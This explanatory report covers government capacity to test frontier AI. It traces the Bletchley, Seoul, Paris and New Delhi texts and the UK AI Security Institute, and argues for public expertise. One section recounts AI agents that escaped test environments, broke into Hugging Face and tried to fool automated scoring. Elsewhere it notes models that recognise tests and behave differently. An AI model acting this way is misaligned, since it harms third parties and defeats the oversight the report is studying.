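# Government investment in AI expertise and AI safety research

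## What is public sector AI capability, and what did the Bletchley Declaration ask for?

Public sector AI capability is a government's own ability to understand, test and respond to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It depends on specialists who work for the state, computing power, access to companies' models, research into how to examine those models, and authority to act on the results. Most policy debate about it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies (the developers) build.

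In November 2023 the United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The 28 participating countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, one line of which put public sector capability and scientific research on the agenda for national policy. Several governments have founded AI safety institutes, which test AI models and study their risks. The British institute, AISI, dates from the summit.

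### The five components

A government can pass a law on AI and still lack this ability. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a paper on what states need in order to govern digital systems, gives an example from banking. The Basel II rules required internationally active banks to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance, but regulators lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed. This gap became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis had other causes, so the case is weak evidence that better-equipped supervisors would have averted it, but it does show that a supervisor can receive every document the rules require and still learn very little from them.

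A developer might offer a government body a new AI model to test three weeks before release. The body would want to find out whether the model could help an attacker break into a company's network, and whether a determined user could get around the safeguards against such use.

Without its own experts, the body can do little more than read the developer's test report. It needs engineers who can run the model and build tests for it, and someone who knows network intrusion well enough to tell working attack code from code that only looks plausible. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists both technical and domain expertise among the things a state needs of its own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites fixed government pay scales and lengthy hiring timelines as obstacles to recruiting such people.

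Computing power limits how much testing a body can do. A model may fail a task nine times and succeed on the tenth, so testers run each task repeatedly, and a long task in which the model writes and executes code can take hours. A body without its own machines must run fewer tests or borrow the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to see the test questions. Public computing power reduces that dependence, although a developer that keeps the model on its own servers still controls part of the set-up. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* treats public computing power as a direct support for independent testing and also looks at the rules on who may use the machines. Those rules matter because testers can't use a national supercomputer if universities and start-ups have booked all of it.

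Model access means the permission and the technical means to test. If a developer offers only the version that customers will get, the model will refuse most requests for attack code, and testers will not know whether it lacks the skill or the safeguards are blocking it. They need both a version with the safeguards switched off, to measure the skill, and the ordinary version, to measure the safeguards. A state can also lose access to frontier models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, calls the terms on which this can happen a current security question. Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, offer partial protection because no foreign government can switch them off. The paper adds that later frontier generations may not be released openly.

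Research gives a test score its meaning. Suppose the model breaks into a simulated network in three runs out of ten. The figure may overstate the danger, because nobody was defending the simulated network. It may also understate it, because a more skilful operator would have got more out of the model. Without earlier work on how test results relate to real attacks, the testers cannot say which. Governments and developers both conceded the difficulty in 2023: in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on a session at the Bletchley summit, they acknowledged that comprehensive and effective evaluation is a complex technical challenge. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.)

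Authority determines what the body can do after the test. If the body finds that the model does help attackers but has no authority to act, its finding is only advice, and the developer can release on schedule. Authority may be as limited as a right to warn the operators of power grids, or to test again once the developer has repaired the safeguards, without any power to stop a release. *Sovereign by necessity?* includes a legal power to audit deployed systems among the things a state should secure for itself. A government with only authority, however, is in the same position as the bank regulators of 2008. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* describes that condition as formal authority over systems whose actual behaviour nobody can verify.

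The related term "sovereign AI" refers to a broader ambition, national control over the infrastructure, data and models a country depends on. *Sovereign by necessity?* judges that training frontier models is out of reach for most countries. It recommends a cheaper portfolio: domestic infrastructure that runs open or licensed models for sensitive government work, authority over data, and national models adapted for languages and fields that the world market ignores. A country could build most of that and still be unable to test a new frontier model. Officials also haven't settled what the term means. A UK Parliament committee's list of follow-up points includes defining sovereign AI capability and explaining how to measure it.

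### Three kinds of AI spending

Budget announcements often group together different kinds of AI spending. A government may pay to use AI in public services, for example by buying a tax office an automated assistant. It may pay scientists to use AI in their own fields, such as drug discovery. Or it may fund AI safety research, which studies what AI systems can do, how they fail and how people can keep them under control. Only safety research directly adds to a government's ability to test frontier models.

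The sums run together easily. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written ministerial statement of 9 November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed the following:

- £100 million for AI in the life sciences;
- £118 million for AI skills, including postgraduate research centres, scholarships and a visa scheme;
- £80 million for AI development work in Africa, jointly with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others;
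- £32 million for UK Biobank, a health research database, through a philanthropic partnership.

That comes to £330 million, part of it from other governments and donors. The same statement announced the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models and studies their safety, but the department gave no figure for its funding. The total is therefore a poor measure of British spending on AI safety, because it leaves out the institute and mostly covers other work.

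The categories do overlap. Some of the students who benefit from the skills money may end up testing models for the state. A ministry that buys an AI system for a benefits office also has to ask its supplier the right questions, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* treats this as an institutional capability, distinct from technical literacy and necessary from the moment of commissioning. The same specialists could help with that purchase and with a frontier model. Even so, it is not hard to account for the categories separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of how governments handle AI, has separate criteria for mandatory rules on the state's own use of AI, a public register of those uses, and published AI governance budgets, including money earmarked for national AI safety institutions.

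### The wording of the declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) sets out a two-part agenda for dealing with frontier AI risk. First, the countries will identify AI safety risks of common concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Second, each country will build its own "risk-based" policies, with stricter measures for greater dangers. The signatories accepted that these policies would differ with national circumstances and legal systems.

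The Bletchley Declaration's national policy measures include more transparency from the private actors that develop frontier AI, appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and, last, "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research".

These items depend on one another. Transparency gives a government the developer's account of a model. Metrics define what would count as dangerous, and tools test the model against those metrics. The government also needs people who can use the tools and read the developer's account critically. This capability is the only item on the list that plainly belongs to the state. Companies, universities or standards bodies could supply the metrics and tools.

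The declaration doesn't make clear whether "public sector" describes the research as well as the "capability". If it does, the signatories had research inside government in mind. If not, a country could satisfy the research half with grants to universities. What governments have done since is compatible with either reading.

The declaration does not define "relevant" either, though the context narrows it. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so relevant capability would include people who know those fields. It would not include a hospital's diagnostic software or a chemist's use of AI, because the declaration mentions health, education and science much earlier, among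 the benefits of the technology. The declaration also refers to "AI capacity building" in developing countries, which sounds like public sector capability but is meant to support sustainable growth and narrow the development gap. This difference became important at later summits.

The Bletchley Declaration states that those who develop unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluation. The signatories intended state testing to complement the companies' own testing, not replace it.

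Outside the two-point agenda, the governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Under the agenda, each country develops capability at home, as its circumstances allow. The network is a collective effort to supply policymakers with the best available science. It includes existing collaboration between two or more countries, so the resolution did not require a new organisation. In a parallel text, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international report on the state of the science.

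### Who endorsed it, and what it leaves out

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, as did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and most of the larger European economies. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

The signatories took on no legal obligation. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records, under "non-binding instruments", that the member states had unanimously approved the summit communiqué by 30 October 2023. The signatories also made no measurable commitments on public capability: they set no amount of money, no deadline, no institution that a country should create, and no duty to report. The closest the text comes to a date is the signatories' hope of meeting again in 2024.

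Fortune (2023) noted that the declaration contained few firm commitments or tangible measures, and attributed this to the novelty of the exercise and the need for compromise between rivals with conflicting interests and legal systems. That is a fair defence of the text as diplomacy, but the clause on capability is close to useless as a standard for judging governments. A country that hired two advisers and a country that built a large testing institute would both meet it, because both have developed some relevant capability. Nobody can therefore check a claim that a government has "met its Bletchley commitment" on this point. A checkable clause might have used criteria like those in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which include, besides the published budget, a permanent body or post responsible for AI governance and an inspection report by an audit or oversight body since 2024.

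### The ambition to invest

At the summit, governments agreed to invest in public capability, as accounts often mention, but they did so in a separate text with fewer participants. The declaration mentions investment only once, in a remark about how fast investment in the technology is happening.

The investment language comes from the summit's second day, 2 November 2023, when ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, to discuss testing new models. China was not in the group. According to the chair's statement from the UK Government, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing" and for other safety research, including the science of evaluation. They also planned to explore secondments (temporary postings between organisations), to arrange research collaboration,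 and to share evaluation results with other countries where the model would be used. They recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated. These plans are much more specific than the declaration, but the investment depends on each government's circumstances and has no set sum or date.

A UK Government press release on the same day restated the plan as a "shared ambition to invest" and correctly attributed it to the testing statement. A week later, the ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed the ambition among measures that attendees had agreed "over the two days", next to the testing agreement and the scientific report, so a hurried reader could easily attribute it to all 28 countries. Further down, the department wrote that participating countries had "committed", depending on their circumstances, to develop state-led evaluation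 and safety research. This was firmer wording than the press release had used, although the underlying text had not changed. When the department described the declaration itself, it claimed only that countries had committed to collaborate further on a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

The ministerial statement gives a clearer account of what public capability is for than anything in the declaration. The department said investment would let governments "steward industry effectively and directly scrutinise from a technical standpoint". This joins two of the components, authority and expertise, that a government could otherwise fund separately.

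### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration supporting efforts already under way among them to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, including supervisory bodies. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents from the meeting. Each country could choose what form its institutions took, and supporting existing efforts did not commit any country to start one. But a government that founded an institute could now cite an international declaration that named AI safety institutes.

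In an annex on the science of AI safety, the leaders listed steps they might take together: strengthening one another's research and testing capacities, sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, jointly building evaluations and data sets, and setting up shared technical resources. They also stated an intention to report progress, which Bletchley had lacked, but did not settle who would report what to whom.

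Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a further statement on the second day. This broader group included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, but again not China. The ministers planned to share best practices and evaluation data sets through their institutes. They were more cautious about testing than the smaller group at Bletchley, which had spoken of seeing that external evaluations take place. The ministers spoke of "promoting credible external evaluations", and only for systems that could pose severe risks. The only target date they set was for proposals on risk thresholds, not public capacity. They hoped to have these proposals ready before the following summit in France.

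The ministerial text also illustrates the three kinds of spending. Safety institutes appear under "Safety". The use of AI in administration, welfare, education and healthcare appears under "Innovation", as does help for researchers who want to use AI in their own fields. The text mentions financial investment only under "Innovation", where ministers described funding AI innovation as part of a government's role. Nobody at Seoul repeated the Bletchley group's plan to invest in testing. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) shows that the EU again treated the documents as a non-binding instrument.

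The final statement of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, dropped the subject of public testing capacity (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It has no passage on safety institutes or on a state's ability to test models, though it praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and notes the voluntary commitments that began there. The French hosts had chosen a wider programme. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the summit's five topics as AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

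The Paris text does use "capacity", in the same sense as the development passage at Bletchley. The signatories wanted to help developing countries build AI capacities, and the founding members of a new Public Interest AI platform would support projects in data, computing power, talent, financing and audit. Governments also planned to build public expertise on other questions through a network of observatories on AI and employment and, with the International Energy Agency, an observatory on AI's energy use. These plans may be worthwhile, but they would not help the testers in the three-week example.

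Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed in Paris, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the UK would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. Neither response concerned public testing capacity, so the refusals are not evidence that either government had changed its mind about it.

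Both countries returned for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026. Within a week, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration, available from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses some of the Bletchley vocabulary with a different meaning. Under "Science", the participants discussed access to research infrastructure so that more countries could use AI in scientific work, and took note of a voluntary network of AI for Science institutions. The Bletchley network was to study the safety of frontier AI, while this one is for scientists who use AI as an instrument, so it falls under the second kind of spending rather than the third.

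On security, the New Delhi participants recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary and non-binding collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country may adapt. A small government testing team could use this collection, but the government would first have to hire the team. The closest the participants came to a promise about government staff was the phrase "training of public officials", one item in a passage on AI skills for the whole workforce.

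The most definite language on public capacity in these texts came from the group of ten countries and the EU, while the two texts with the most signatories, from Paris and New Delhi, have none. The number of signatories does not fully explain the difference. The 27 countries behind the Seoul ministerial statement still gave safety institutes a role, and the Paris and New Delhi hosts had set out to discuss other things. A government that wants international backing for a testing institute in 2026 still has to cite what was agreed in Seoul.

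## Why should governments pay for AI expertise instead of relying on companies and outside auditors?

A government can learn about frontier models without hiring specialists by reading developers' own test results, using the findings of non-profit research groups, or requiring each developer to hire a licensed auditor. There are four main arguments for also paying for public expertise. Firms spend too little on safety knowledge because others share the benefit. Developers know much more about their models than officials do. A state without experts has to take its advice from the companies it oversees. Some tests need classified knowledge.

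### Safety knowledge as a public good

Published safety research is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily keep it from others. If one developer pays for and publishes a study of how models hide their abilities during tests, every rival can use the results.

Some invented numbers show why firms might leave such a study undone. Suppose it costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five firms. The total value is 20, twice the cost, but a firm that paid for the study alone would lose 6. The firms could also split the bill:

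| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each firm that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | (none stay out) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

All five firms gain if they all pay, but any one of them gains more by letting the other four pay. If two firms stay out, the remaining three still gain slightly, but if a third leaves, the study costs the last two more than it is worth to them. So at least three firms have to agree to pay, and each would rather be one of the two that pay nothing. Five firms might settle this among themselves. If fifty firms shared the same total value, at 0.4 each, 25 of them would have to pay just to cover the cost.

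Even firms that cooperate may underinvest when most of the benefit goes to the public. Suppose instead that the study is worth 1 to each of the five firms and 15 to members of the public, who would suffer less fraud. The total value is still 20, but the firms together gain only 5, so they would not spend 10 on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may also fall behind faster competitors.

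*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formal model and finds a more mixed result. In the model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Safety training by the developer helps every agency, while training by one agency helps only that agency. The developer recovers only part of the benefit through the access fees it negotiates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit because they compete with one another. The model supports the public-good argument for developers, but only for lower-impact errors, since it leaves out catastrophic risks.

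*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is likely to be underfunded because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to other firms. The paper calls public grants essential but also suggests a private substitute. If the law required developers to insure themselves through an insurer they jointly owned, they would in effect have to fund safety research together. In the first example, the insurer would collect 2 from each firm, and each firm would end up 2 better off without public money.

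The public-good argument justifies collective funding, but it does not show that the researchers should work for the state. A government could give the money to a university, though it would still need someone who could tell a useful study from a useless one. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. It recommends that government also put larger sums into important areas where progress is harder, such as supply chain security. A grant officer without technical advice would struggle to judge proposals in those areas, and most of the people who could advise work for the developers or hope for their funding.

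### What officials cannot see or judge

A developer knows how it trained a model, what went wrong in internal tests and when it plans to release the next one, while officials mostly know what the developer has published. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, submitted to the White House science office, the research organisation GovAI argued that regulators needed to know more about frontier AI development and that developers should have to let external experts examine their models.

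More disclosure helps only if the people who receive it can evaluate it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that disclosure works best for simple systems. COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps the method secret, so any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Some recent frontier models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and full access to a model's internal workings does not solve that problem. To test these models, officials need people who can design tests that the models are less likely to recognise.

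Rost's contrasting case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025. Its reviewers can still assess most of them, and it can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement. The six cases don't establish whether the FDA does better because it is a mature institution or because the devices are simpler, but they do show that a public body's own staff can examine a company's product, at least while they can understand it.

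Officials without expert staff have to ask someone else what a test result means, and the best-informed people usually work for the company that produced it. Even an honest company may recommend a benchmark on which its own model does well, or dismiss a risk that its engineers have never looked for. Over time, the regulator comes to share the industry's view of what is normal. This is a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) saw this danger in the EU's plans for checking high-risk AI systems, and warned that industry could end up assessing its own work unless governments helped to write the standards.

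Governments can also draw on classified knowledge, though fewer tests require it. Whittlestone and Clark briefly note that some security monitoring relies on data available only to governments. Similarly, to test whether a model can help build a weapon, the examiner needs to know the correct answer, which may be a state secret. A government can give private contractors security clearance, so its own staff don't have to do all the work. But it has to choose the contractors, control the secrets and understand the findings, and it cannot hand those duties to the developer.

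### The 2021 proposal and what came later

Two years before the Bletchley summit, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments repeatedly measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that changes would show up. Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Clark was at Anthropic, a developer that this monitoring would cover. They pointed out that governments routinely used figures on inflation and road traffic but had no systematic measures for AI, and that convening experts whenever officials needed information was too slow.

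Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018, a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its systems in response. The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Gender Shades had itself built on an earlier NIST data set and method, so the government's measurement work had helped outside researchers find the problem. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such checks continuously, because companies keep changing their systems after an audit.

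They gave three reasons for doing this inside government. Officials could fit the work to the decisions they had to make, staff would gain skills that other departments could use, and government could reuse its tools without depending on a supplier. Outside researchers could still do much of the work if government set the objectives and kept the core data sets and search tools.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a programme, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments had no means to deal with. They also predicted that unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried, badly informed laws, and that industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests. Their predictions are hard to assess now because they gave no dates beyond "the coming years" and no way to tell whether a prediction had failed.

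Under the proposal, governments would study published research and products on sale, with no more information than an ordinary customer could expect. They would not depend on a company's cooperation, so it could not pressure them by threatening to withdraw it, but they could not study models the company had not released.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) adds that companies' promises need to be verified. Several developers have published thresholds at which a model's abilities would trigger extra safeguards, but the thresholds differ, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm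 whether a model has crossed one.

Mengesha and colleagues also consider what a government would do in a crisis. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, they ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult, and what legal powers it would need. In a pilot exercise, they judged that governments could rarely improvise the necessary abilities in time. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and treat the results as illustrative.

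### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

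Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give the sequence of events:

- **11 to 13 July:** the attack reached its peak.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible.
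- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced this publicly.

So Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, but also wrote that its own security team had discovered it. The later timeline puts OpenAI's alert three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

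Both companies investigated with outside help. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it was working with cybersecurity forensic specialists. OpenAI had advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the models had done. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour.

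METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when they raised questions about the data. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

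OpenAI set the dates that the team could examine. The investigation covered seven questions and excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report.

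The outside team did change the public account. In July, OpenAI's preliminary explanation was that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. A company can get its first explanation wrong even when it has all the records, and outsiders with partial access can correct it.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies and that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

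Public bodies had a small part in these events. Law enforcement received Hugging Face's report. AISI had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and OpenAI cited the results as evidence that such models were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. But the outside investigators OpenAI named were all private organisations.

Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but it was about a separate case involving a German wiki. According to Fortune, the EU's deadline for reporting serious incidents is 15 days, or two days for the most severe. Officials would have heard nothing from OpenAI before 20 July under any deadline, because the company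 did not yet know it had anything to report.

A public team would probably not have spotted the attack sooner, since it took place inside a private company's systems and then on another company's servers. The monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed would not have covered the main model, because no customer could buy it. A public team with a legal right of access could have improved the investigation by choosing its own questions, examining the earlier incidents and publishing without the company's approval.

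### How the alternatives compare

Developers will always do most of the testing, because they have the models months before anyone else and can fix what they find. But the July case shows the risk of leaving monitoring to the company alone, since its monitoring failed and outsiders had no way to know. Mengesha and colleagues add that, without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to outweigh voluntary restraint.

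Non-profit evaluators can supply skills that a government lacks, and METR did so at short notice. Public funding could make them less dependent on donated services, but it would not give them a right of access to companies. If a developer declines to invite them, or invites them for only two days, they have no remedy. A government could give an evaluator legal access without employing its staff, which may be the quickest arrangement for a state with few specialists of its own.

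Under a licensing system, private auditors could have a legal right to examine models and records. The government would approve the auditors, and developers would pay them. This would bring in private money and let auditors compete for staff without being bound by government pay scales. But a developer may choose the most lenient auditor, and an auditor that fails a large client may lose its business. The regulator can remove most of that pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee it collects from developers.

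Government staff must still decide what the auditors test, repeat some of their work and know when to withdraw a licence. Otherwise the regulator would rely on audit reports it could not check, as bank supervisors relied on risk models before 2008. Licensed auditors can therefore make the public team smaller, but they cannot replace it. Compulsory insurance has a similar limit, because an insurer has reason to check a developer whose accidents lead to claims, but much less reason to worry about harms that no victim can trace to a particular model.

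### Objections to public expertise

Governments may be too slow to keep up with AI development. They take time to hire, they pay less than developers do, and a new model can appear before officials have finished assessing the previous one. But a government that waits for an emergency will be slower still. METR's team started work at OpenAI eight days after the company admitted responsibility. A department with no specialists could hardly have done that. Whittlestone and Clark suggest starting with small projects in existing agencies, each tied to a decision that officials have to make. Faster testing does not help if ministers take months to consider the results, and Whittlestone and Clark warn that a measurement body could fail because it had no connection to the right parts of government.

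Another worry is that public money will replace private money. The three firms in the table might have agreed to fund the study themselves. If the state pays the 10 first, the firms save their contributions and the public gets no additional research. In AI safety, a government can reduce this risk by supporting work that mainly benefits the public and leaving firms to fund methods that improve their own products. Telling the two apart takes some technical judgement, which is itself a reason for governments to have specialists.

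Developers can capture officials too. A public tester may hope for a job at the company whose model they are testing, and a public body that depends on voluntary access has much the same incentive as METR to avoid offending the developer that grants it. A legal right of access, limits on testers moving directly to a developer, and a duty to publish findings all help. So does keeping non-profit and academic evaluators in the field, because they can challenge a public body that has become too close to developers.

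Finally, a government test may give a model credibility it has not earned. A developer can advertise that a government institute examined its product, and customers may take this as official approval. The amount of work behind such a claim varies widely. An opinion column in Mint put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its US counterpart's at $10 million. Even a thorough test can miss a danger if the model recognises the test and behaves well during it.

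A public body can answer part of this objection by publishing what it tested, how long it spent, what access it had and what it left out, as METR did for its investigation. It should also refuse to let developers describe a test as a certificate of safety. Some customers will still read "government-tested" as "safe", so a body that has only a few days with a model may be better off keeping its name out of the launch announcement.

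## How did the United Kingdom build its AI Security Institute?

AISI began as a temporary team. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million in start-up money for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, and by September it had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth wrote that month that the responsible ministry had employed one full-time specialist in frontier AI when he arrived.

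That ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was only a few months old. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, ministers turned the taskforce into a standing body, the AI Safety Institute, and kept Hogarth as chair. They also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024/25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

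Ministers set the institute up as a directorate, an ordinary division of a department, so they did not need an Act of Parliament. It could start work within weeks, using DSIT's payroll, buildings and legal identity. The drawback is that ministers can also rename, move or close a directorate without asking Parliament. They have since renamed this one and moved it to another department.

### From safety to security

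The UK Government announced the new name, AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

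The government gave several reasons for the change. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a copy of the announcement on the website of the trade association ADS, describes the new team and a "deepening partnership with the national security community" as the next stage of the institute's existing work. Officials also linked the change to economic growth, because they had published a plan for wider use of AI a few weeks earlier and wanted the public to trust the technology.

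The announcement was inconsistent about how much would change. In it, Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, but it also called the new arrangement a "reset".

Critics thought the remit had become narrower. The 2023 plan had included evaluating AI's effects on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches those effects, objected to the removal of bias from the remit. An AI system that wrongly turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group harms people now, whereas much of what AISI tests for has not happened yet.

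There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way. Anyone with access to a lender's records can test its software for bias, but very few organisations can test an unreleased model for skill in making weapons, so a small public body might sensibly concentrate on that. This division helps people with complaints about bias only if another public body has the staff to investigate their complaints.

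The new name suggests a bigger change than the institute's later work bears out. On its website in June 2026, the AI Security Institute still listed research on these questions:

- how far AI systems can assist with cyber-attacks;
- whether safeguards prevent misuse;
- whether AI systems reliably behave as intended (alignment);
- how people can oversee a system that does not (control);
- whether a system can do its own AI research, copy itself or evade control (autonomy);
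- how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy;
- how society can become more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI.

Several of these are safety questions that would arise even without criminals or hostile states. The critics were right about bias and discrimination, which are missing from the list, but AISI continued to study loss of control and the effects of AI on society.

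Working more closely with the intelligence agencies can give testers the secret information that some weapons-related tests of AI models require. But the testers can't publish results that reveal those secrets, which makes it harder for other scientists to find their mistakes.

### Teams and leaders

By June 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It also funds outside research through grants worth more than £15 million. The institute says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government", with private-sector expertise and speed.

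The AI Security Institute's job advertisements in October 2026 give some idea of how it divides its work. Under "risks", it was hiring for its cyber and autonomous systems team and its chemical and biological team. Under "solutions", it was hiring for alignment and for a red team, which attacks a model's safeguards to find their weaknesses. It had separate vacancies in human influence and in the team that runs its core technology. It also invited interest in "agentic controls and forensics", expertise that an investigator of the Hugging Face attack would have needed.

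The institute's leadership changed considerably in 2026. In June its interim director was Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, who had replaced Oliver Ilott. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was chief technology officer and also the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist and Chris Summerfield was research director. Between them, they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

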